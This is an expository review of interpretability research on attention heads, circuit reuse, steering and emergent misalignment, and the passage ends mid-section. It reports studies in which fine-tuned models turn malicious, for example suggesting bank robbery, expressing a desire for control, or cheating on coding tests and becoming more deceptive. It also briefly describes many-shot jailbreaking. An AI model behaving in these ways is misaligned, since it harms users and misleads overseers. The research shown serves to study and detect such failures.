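Later work found another kind of head that helps models learn from examples. When a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and then gives one more country, certain heads produce a "function vector" that encodes the task of naming a country's capital. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples makes the model perform the task.

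Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its earlier average. The head scored highly if this made the right answer more likely.

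In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap. In the others, the overlap was only 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating many induction heads would therefore remove some function-vector heads too.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablating heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then reduced performance on ten-example prompts only about as much as ablating random heads did, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

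This is consistent with the 2022 measurements. When Yin and Steinhardt used the older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this advantage shrank as models grew. Researchers had been using "in-context learning" to mean two abilities that depend on different heads.

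Function-vector heads are evidence of reuse, because the same heads contribute to many tasks while carrying a different vector for each. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads on 26 tasks and tested the effect of ablating them on 19 others, a few of which were variants of existing tasks.

A head can also change function during training. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also considered that these heads might perform both functions, with the induction score falling only because their attention becomes more varied. They found this harder to reconcile with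 the damage from ablating function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

A head's attention pattern alone is not enough to determine what the head does. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some important heads in the model GPT-J attend like induction heads when a prompt contains examples, but not when it contains repeated random tokens.

### A circuit for names and a circuit for colours

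Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether models reuse structures larger than single heads. They began with a circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 Small in 2022. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "Matthew and Robert had fun at school. Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew".

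Their other task was Colored Objects. Each prompt contains one solved example, followed by a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question such as what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Small did poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it completes names with much the same circuit as GPT-2 Small.

They found the circuits by path patching, a form of patching in which the change reaches only chosen later parts. This reveals which heads affect which others. Both circuits have three main steps:

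| Step | Completing a name | Naming a colour |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Robert" has appeared before | Largely the same heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before |
| Guide the choice | Inhibition heads signal which name to avoid | Content-gatherer heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew" | Largely the same mover heads copy "blue" |

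The name circuit also has a negative mover head, which makes "Robert" less likely.

The two circuits contain 32 different heads and share 25 of them (78%). Three inhibition heads and the negative mover head are only in the name circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random circuits of these sizes would share about two. Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because its solution looked similar to the one for names, so the 78% shows how much two circuits can overlap rather than how much they usually do.

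They also stopped the content gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what the model would get by picking one of the three listed colours at random. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 49.9%.

### Making one circuit behave like the other

GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. When it was wrong, it always named one of the other two colours in the list. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and didn't help the model choose between them.

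Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%.

The increase in accuracy is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the heads attend to the wrong ones. The negative mover head makes whatever it attends to less likely, so directing its attention to wrong answers should raise accuracy even if the two tasks have nothing else in common.

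The effect on the mover heads is more informative because the researchers didn't change those heads directly. In the name circuit, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. If the inhibition heads can do the same for colours, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours after the intervention. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

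The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works the same way in both tasks when the inhibition heads receive the right signal. This is evidence of shared function as well as shared location. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the connection for colours, since the inhibition heads slightly hindered the right answer without the intervention.

### Other tasks and larger models

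Merullo and colleagues also compared these circuits with the circuits for two less similar tasks. In one task, the model gives a plausible end year for a war that began in, say, 1732. The circuit for this task shares 3 of its 18 components with the name circuit and 4 with the colour circuit. In the other task, the model names a country's capital, and 4 of the circuit's 16 components also appear in both the name and colour circuits.

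These overlaps of 17–25% are shares of one circuit, while the 78% is a share of two circuits combined. The name circuit shares 25 of its 29 heads with the colour circuit, which is 86% when measured as a share of the name circuit alone. The difference in overlap between similar and dissimilar tasks is therefore larger than it appears from the published percentages.

The four parts that appear in all three circuits are all mover heads. In the name task, a mover head attends to "Matthew" and promotes "Matthew". In the capitals task, it attends to "France" and promotes "Paris", because earlier layers have added information about the country at that position. The head therefore copies the word it attends to in the name task but not in the capitals task. It moves information in both, but attention heads in general do that, so this description would be close to relabelling.

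The name and colour tasks shared fewer heads in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads that most directly affected the answer in each task. The two lists had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten heads listed for the name task in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads in both tasks, and another acted as a negative mover head in both. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more available paths, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads. Counting shared heads can therefore underestimate shared function as well as overestimate it.

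### Every head shared, but the algorithm fails

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the original name circuit in GPT-2 Small on prompts that its supposed algorithm can't handle. The algorithm finds all the names, discards any that the text repeats, and outputs the one that remains. Suppose John and Mary go to the store, Mary is happy, and John gives someone a drink. Both names appear twice, so the algorithm would discard both. The model still prefers "Mary" with about 89% confidence.

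They also tried prompts in which Mary appears three times and John twice. To evaluate the circuit on its own, they replaced activity along every path outside it with an average. They then measured the logit difference, which is zero if the model has no preference between the names and grows as it favours the right one:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
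| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the new prompts, the circuit alone did better than the whole model, which means that it wasn't faithful.

Nainani and colleagues traced the extra success to how they had isolated the circuit. Their procedure cut the heads that detect repetition off from every name except the second "John". These heads could therefore signal only that John was repeated, so later heads always suppressed the wrong answer. In the full model, the heads that detect repetition also receive input from Mary's second mention, and one inhibition head splits its attention between the two names. The researchers called the artefact "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second mention of the subject.

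When researchers searched for circuits again using the new prompts, they found all the original heads and no others. The connections overlapped by 92% for the prompts with both names twice and by 85% for the prompts with three mentions. Most of the heads also kept their individual functions, but the account of how the heads combine to choose an answer failed. So researchers can find the same heads in two circuits and still lack an algorithm that explains both.

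### Does overlap predict how well a model does?

If two tasks share a mechanism, overlap between their circuits should help predict the model's behaviour. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

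For each format, they estimated how much each neuron in the model's non-attention layers (called MLP layers) affected the choice between the model's own answers to a sum and to the same problem with plus and minus swapped. They took the top 1% of these neurons as the circuit, then divided the number of neurons shared with the digit circuit by the number in either circuit:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit |
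|---|---|---|
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit. This is far more than the 1% we would expect by chance, but most of the English circuit's neurons are still not in the digit circuit.

Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and in Spanish (0.58). The correlation in Italian was 0.47, which was not statistically significant with only 13 models. Some other difference between the models might explain both their accuracy and their overlap.

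Comparing problems within a single model avoids this. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly each worded problem engaged the digit circuit. Models were more likely to answer correctly when a problem engaged the circuit more strongly, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Answers were almost always wrong when a problem barely engaged the circuit, and sometimes wrong even when it engaged the circuit strongly.

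They confirmed the pattern by patching. They ran each problem with its signs swapped and copied in the digit circuit's activity from the original problem. The more this restored the model's original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. The relationship was much weaker when they patched random neurons instead.

Separate accounts of digits and words would give no reason to expect these results, so the results are evidence of a real dependence between the formats. However, a simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness about as well as the digit circuit or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English, compared with 11.0% for the circuit. The corresponding figures were 20.4% and 5.3% in Spanish, and 11.1% and 6.0% in Italian. The circuit measure still added information in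 all three languages.

De Varda and colleagues say they can tell whether two formats engage the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute. They also have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy. Their experiments therefore show that sharing neurons matters to performance, but they don't identify a shared algorithm.

### Weighing evidence or saying yes?

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen looked for attention heads using one task and tested them on a very different one. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C in varying proportions, followed by a request for one of two words, such as "yes" or "no". Neither answer was correct, but the model's preference shifted with the number of Bs. They then chose eight heads that accounted for much of this shift.

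In the new task, the model read sixteen short reports about, for example, whether an item was open or closed. It had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other, and it was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating the eight heads reduced accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating eight heads chosen using the reports reduced it by 15.2 points.

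The researchers chose the heads before using any reports, so they couldn't have selected them for the overlap. But both tasks ended in "yes" or "no". The heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might only help to produce those two words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. They intervened only at the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so a shared role in producing the answer is quite plausible.

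Their tests with other answer words suggest that the choice of words does matter. When ablated, heads chosen for the pair "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the shift between "yes" and "no", but only 38% of the shift between "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" accounted for 64% of the latter shift. In a larger scan, a fixed set of heads passed both of the team's thresholds for strong reuse in only 6% of 1,024 combinations of answer words and letter orders.

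One could distinguish the explanations by keeping the reports but asking the model to name the state with more support. If the eight heads weigh evidence, ablating them should still reduce accuracy. If they only help the model answer yes or no, ablating them should have little effect on this task but reduce accuracy on yes-or-no questions that don't involve counting.

### Addition: one method or many rules?

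*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters solve bare problems such as "226 – 68 =". It did not find a reusable algorithm, although arithmetic seems like a natural place for one, since the same method works for any two numbers. In these models, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later MLP layers produce the answer.

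About 200 neurons in each of those layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Many follow simple rules. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Others respond to a pattern in only one of the numbers and pass information to later layers. For "226 – 68 =", several such rules each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer.

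Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". They classified 91% of the most important neurons for each operation as following at least one recognisable rule. A neuron qualified if more than 60% of the relevant prompts matched the rule, so the classification is loose. They also found that about 45% of the important neurons for each of the four operations (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) were unique to that operation. The rest were shared with at least one other operation.

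In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported a kind of reuse that seems to support the opposite conclusion. They studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found such features active in texts that don't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where the model could work out the year from the journal's volume number.

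The two findings are compatible because one concerns how many sums a rule covers and the other concerns how many contexts it is used in. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is itself a narrow rule that covers a small fraction of sums. A model can have many such rules and still use each one wherever a suitable sum comes up. Nikankin and colleagues tested only bare arithmetic problems, so they couldn't tell whether the neurons they identified were also active in citations or stories. Lindsey and colleagues found that models reuse rules in different contexts, which doesn't require a single rule that handles every sum.

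The two teams differ on how organised the rules are. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced separate pathways for a sum's approximate size and its last digit. Both descriptions could be right, because the teams studied different models, and Nikankin's team analysed neurons while Lindsey's analysed learned features.

The results of de Varda and colleagues would fit the idea that the model uses a set of partly reusable rules. Their circuits also consist of MLP neurons at the last position, and a worded problem might engage only some of the rules that the model uses for digits. This would explain why the circuits for the two formats only partly overlap, and why engaging the digit circuit helps but does not always produce a correct answer. To test this, researchers could classify the shared neurons by the rules they follow, then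 check whether ablating the neurons for one rule causes the same kinds of errors in "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two".

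## Can one mechanism explain several changes in a model's behaviour?

In two cases, researchers have explained several changes in a language model's behaviour by a single underlying change. One explanation covers both learning from examples in a prompt and steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. It predicts well how the two combine, but learning from examples and steering seem to work differently inside the model. The other explanation covers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. There is good evidence that misaligned models share parts of a mechanism, though mostly among models trained on similar data.

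### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

To make a steering vector, researchers often average a model's activations on texts that show some trait and subtract the average on texts that don't. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes the trait more likely in the output. Earlier theories mostly treated prompts and steering separately. They described examples in a prompt as evidence in Bayesian inference, and attributed the effect of steering to the way models represent concepts as directions.

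Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed that both change the model's "belief" in a concept. Belief here means the probability of a concept $c$, such as answering as a psychopathic character would, against its absence $c'$. Examples add evidence for the concept, while steering changes its prior:

$$\log \frac{p(c|x)}{p(c'|x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

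Here $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt $x$, and $b$ is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The other three numbers describe how strongly the model responds.

The evidence term comes from counting examples. Each example has an answer that fits $c$ but not $c'$, so an ideal learner's evidence would grow in proportion to $N$. Language models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues replaced $N$ with $N^{1-\alpha}$. For the steering term, they assumed the log odds are a linear function of the activations. Adding $m$ times the concept's direction to the activations then shifts the log odds by $a\,m$, regardless of the text.

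Suppose that $b = -6$, $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The probability of the concept is then:

| Examples | No steering | Steering strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The two effects add up in log odds but not in probability. The same steering adds less than two percentage points when there are no examples and 38 points when there are 16. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not:

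$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In this example it is 36 without steering, 16 at strength 1 and 4 at strength 2. Bigelow and colleagues call the line through these points a phase boundary, because a small change in the prompt or the steering can switch the behaviour there. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies it.

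### How well the sum fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. Each prompt contained up to 128 questions about whether the model would say a certain statement, all answered as the persona would answer, followed by a new question. They varied the steering strength and fitted the equation to average behaviour, leaving out some strengths each time to test its predictions:

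| Test | Correlation on held-out strengths |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, same personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, same personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits the model already tends to claim, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |
| Labelling the sentiment of sentences with the labels swapped | 0.96 |

The predicted crossover points also correlated with the observed ones, at 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

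These figures are impressive for an equation with four fitted parameters, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, so many smooth curves would have predicted them well. Every fit also included data that combined prompts with steering. A harder test would be to fit the steering term without examples and the evidence term without steering, then predict the combinations.

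Still, the sum implies that steering should shift the whole learning curve for examples to the left or right. The separate accounts, which give that learning curve and a response curve for steering, do not imply this. Examples and steering could have interfered with each other, or steering could have stopped mattering after the first few examples.

The equation holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is a strength of 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. With much stronger steering, the answers drift towards chance even after many examples. To account for this, *Why Steering Works* (2026) multiplies the steering effect by a factor that shrinks as activations move away from their normal range. Bigelow and colleagues also found models, such as phi-4-mini, in which steering had no clear effect.

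### Does "belief" add anything?

A good fit doesn't show that the model has anything like a prior. Language models compute a score for each possible token and convert the scores to probabilities, so adding a constant to an answer's score shifts its log odds by that constant. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives such a shift in a simplified model without mentioning belief. The effects of two unrelated mechanisms that each raised the score of the persona's answer would therefore add up in the same way. The mechanisms couldn't both just favour "Yes", though, because the persona's answer is "No" for half of the statements.

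We also can't tell from the sum whether steering changes the prior or adds evidence, because moving $a\,m$ from one term to the other leaves the total unchanged. To distinguish these interpretations, we need predictions on which they differ.

One such prediction is that steering shifts the log odds by the same amount for every input, but this seems to be false. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that 29–43% of test cases moved in the opposite direction to the one intended, depending on how the prompts used to build the vector were written. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages, which would hide these differences between inputs.

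The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts barely overlap, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering towards sadness also affected the model's belief in anger. A third prediction is that, if examples act as evidence, examples that contradict the persona should cancel examples that support it. The persona experiments did not test this, because every example in them supported the persona.

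### Do prompts and steering change the same thing inside?

If steering and examples change the same internal belief, we might expect steering to recreate the state that examples produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this for function vectors, which encode a task demonstrated by examples. The task was changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English to Spanish in Llama. For each test, they wrote one prompt with correct examples and another with the answers shuffled.

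They then tried to make the model perform the task on the shuffled prompt. As a reference, they copied in the last position's activations from the correct prompt at one layer and every later layer:

| Change at a single layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
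| Add the function vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |

At its usual size, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the right one. So the vector changed the answer without recreating the state that the examples had produced at that layer.

Shih and colleagues also demonstrated a genuine change of internal state. They trained models to track a state through a series of moves, then edited one hidden bit of that state. The models applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. A steering vector that changed a belief in this sense should affect whatever the model later computes from that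 belief, not just one answer.

These results don't refute the belief equation, because Shih and colleagues used other tasks and another kind of vector, and intervened at only one position. But Bigelow and colleagues found similar evidence in an exploratory experiment, where they computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples. These vectors became much less similar to the original vector after a single example, and they steered less well at equal length. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) likewise found that popular steering methods don't act the way prompts do. Prompts change activations by different amounts at different tokens, and steering worked better when it imitated this.

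The belief model is therefore best read as a law about outputs. Researchers can use it to estimate how far a given amount of steering can replace examples, but they can't infer from it that ablating the parts used for one would disable the other.

### Emergent misalignment and personas

In the second case, researchers can find the proposed common cause in the activations and remove it. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as teaching material for a security course.

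*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Anyone who explained each dataset separately would still have to explain why they all lead the model to suggest crimes.

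Wang and colleagues looked for a common cause using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

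One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning makes a bad character more active because that is an easy way to make bad advice more likely. The same character also recommends crimes, so the misbehaviour spreads.

The steering results alone are weaker support than they look, because Wang and colleagues selected the features for their effect on misalignment. But the toxic persona feature also predicted results that they hadn't used to select it. It was already more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared only in mixtures with 25–75% bad data. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main evaluation too, but it was more deceptive on others.

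Wang and colleagues also found that good data from one domain could repair damage from another. After 35 training steps with four examples each, correct health advice reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to 0.5%, and secure code reduced it to 0.1%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that such repairs worked across tasks. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the rapid repair in its own experiments to differences in response length between the datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. Fast repair is therefore not clear evidence that a single persona has been switched off.

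### A direction and three heads in common

Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a shared direction without using a sparse autoencoder. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing the direction from many misaligned models made them more aligned, as we would expect if they share a cause. Directions extracted from different models were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

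That left open whether the same components produce the misalignment direction in each model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how much the fine-tuned head pushed the original model's activations towards that version's misalignment direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If the top fives were random, the chance that all three would share even one head would be about one in a thousand.

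They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Trained on | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. This recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three models. But the final tests used only nine prompts, and the medical model had written all the answers used to find the directions. The three models also started from the same weights, so we can conclude little from this about networks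 trained separately.

### Where the shared direction fails

The three datasets in that experiment are all advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from a wider range of data, including insecure code and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. They also rewrote some of the datasets as code while keeping the content:

| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
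|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. In a follow-up ablation, removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. If one shared direction caused the misbehaviour in both models, the second ablation should also have lowered the rate.

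Evidence of transfer between model families can also be misleading. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studied four families. Within most of them, a misalignment direction changed behaviour far more than random directions of the same size did. Directions mapped from one family to another also reduced misbehaviour, but random directions reduced it about as much, so the result doesn't show that the misalignment direction is universal.

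### Distance or persona?

Li and colleagues propose instead that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of answers to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each combination.

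They also compared fine-tuning with prompting a model to be evil. The correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 in the fine-tuned models, close to zero on average when the prompt told the model to be evil, and positive when the prompt contained eight evil examples. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* similarly found that misalignment spread much less when the task changed, even if the topic stayed similar.

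A model that had switched entirely to an evil persona shouldn't behave this way. But while a prompt's distance from the training data predicts where misbehaviour will appear, it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to malice instead of just bad answers. A persona that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data would explain both findings. This version of the persona explanation predicts less than the original because it doesn't imply that every prompt should bring out the persona.

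### A subspace chosen before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning uses an existing persona, researchers should be able to find that persona before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words of the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences in four domains, including code, overlapped far more than random directions would.

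Nadaf fixed this small set of directions before any fine-tuning, so he couldn't have chosen it to fit the outcome. He then removed those directions from the activations throughout training on bad data. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random set of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

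This is the strongest evidence here that the persona is a cause and not just a name for the outcome, but it comes from a single model, and some of the results complicate that reading. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent any reckless speaker. Removing them after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, which suggests that the trained model can produce the same behaviour in other ways. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the same code presented as educational.

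It is also unclear how many behaviours the persona has to explain. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did lead to errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. An explanation that only predicts the overall rate would miss these differences, but a combination of persona features might account for them.

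## Can an explanation from another science hold inside a neural network?

Theories from physics and neuroscience have made successful predictions about neural networks. The clearest success came from a mathematical theory of prediction, which described how a network's activations were arranged before anyone had looked at them. Theories about the brain apply less completely to networks, partly because networks lack some of the parts those theories describe.

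Two fields can share an explanation at three levels:

- Shared vocabulary: researchers borrow a term, and nothing else follows. Attention heads take their name from psychology, but findings about human attention don't tell us what a given head does.
- Shared mathematical structure: the same equations describe both systems, so a result derived for one holds for the other. A weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit oscillate according to the same equation, although the circuit contains no spring.
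- Shared mechanism: corresponding parts do corresponding jobs. A heart and a mechanical pump both have one-way valves, and a leaking valve harms both in the same way.

Shared vocabulary without either of the others is relabelling.

### A shape predicted from the data

Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it to predict how activations would be arranged in small transformers, knowing only the process that generated the training data.

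Their sources were hidden Markov models, which are machines that move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The simplest example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each kind of token it can be about to emit. Someone who starts reading partway through doesn't know the machine's current state but can work out a probability for each possibility. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state. (Bigelow and colleagues used "belief" differently, for the probability of a concept such as a persona.)

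If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief state after seeing token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one particular state to another. Dividing by the denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

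Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. Either this was the fixed 1, which had a probability of 1/3, or it was a random bit that came out as 1, which had a probability of 1/6. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the machine is about to emit a random bit with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3. Some other belief states are:

| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
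|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A network that only had to predict the next token could treat the two histories alike. But they lead to very different predictions for the token after that, so a network that has to predict every token in a sequence does better if it distinguishes between them.

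Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. This source has only seven belief states. Another source, Mess3, also has three hidden states, but its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain this fractal in its activations.

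### How well the geometry fits

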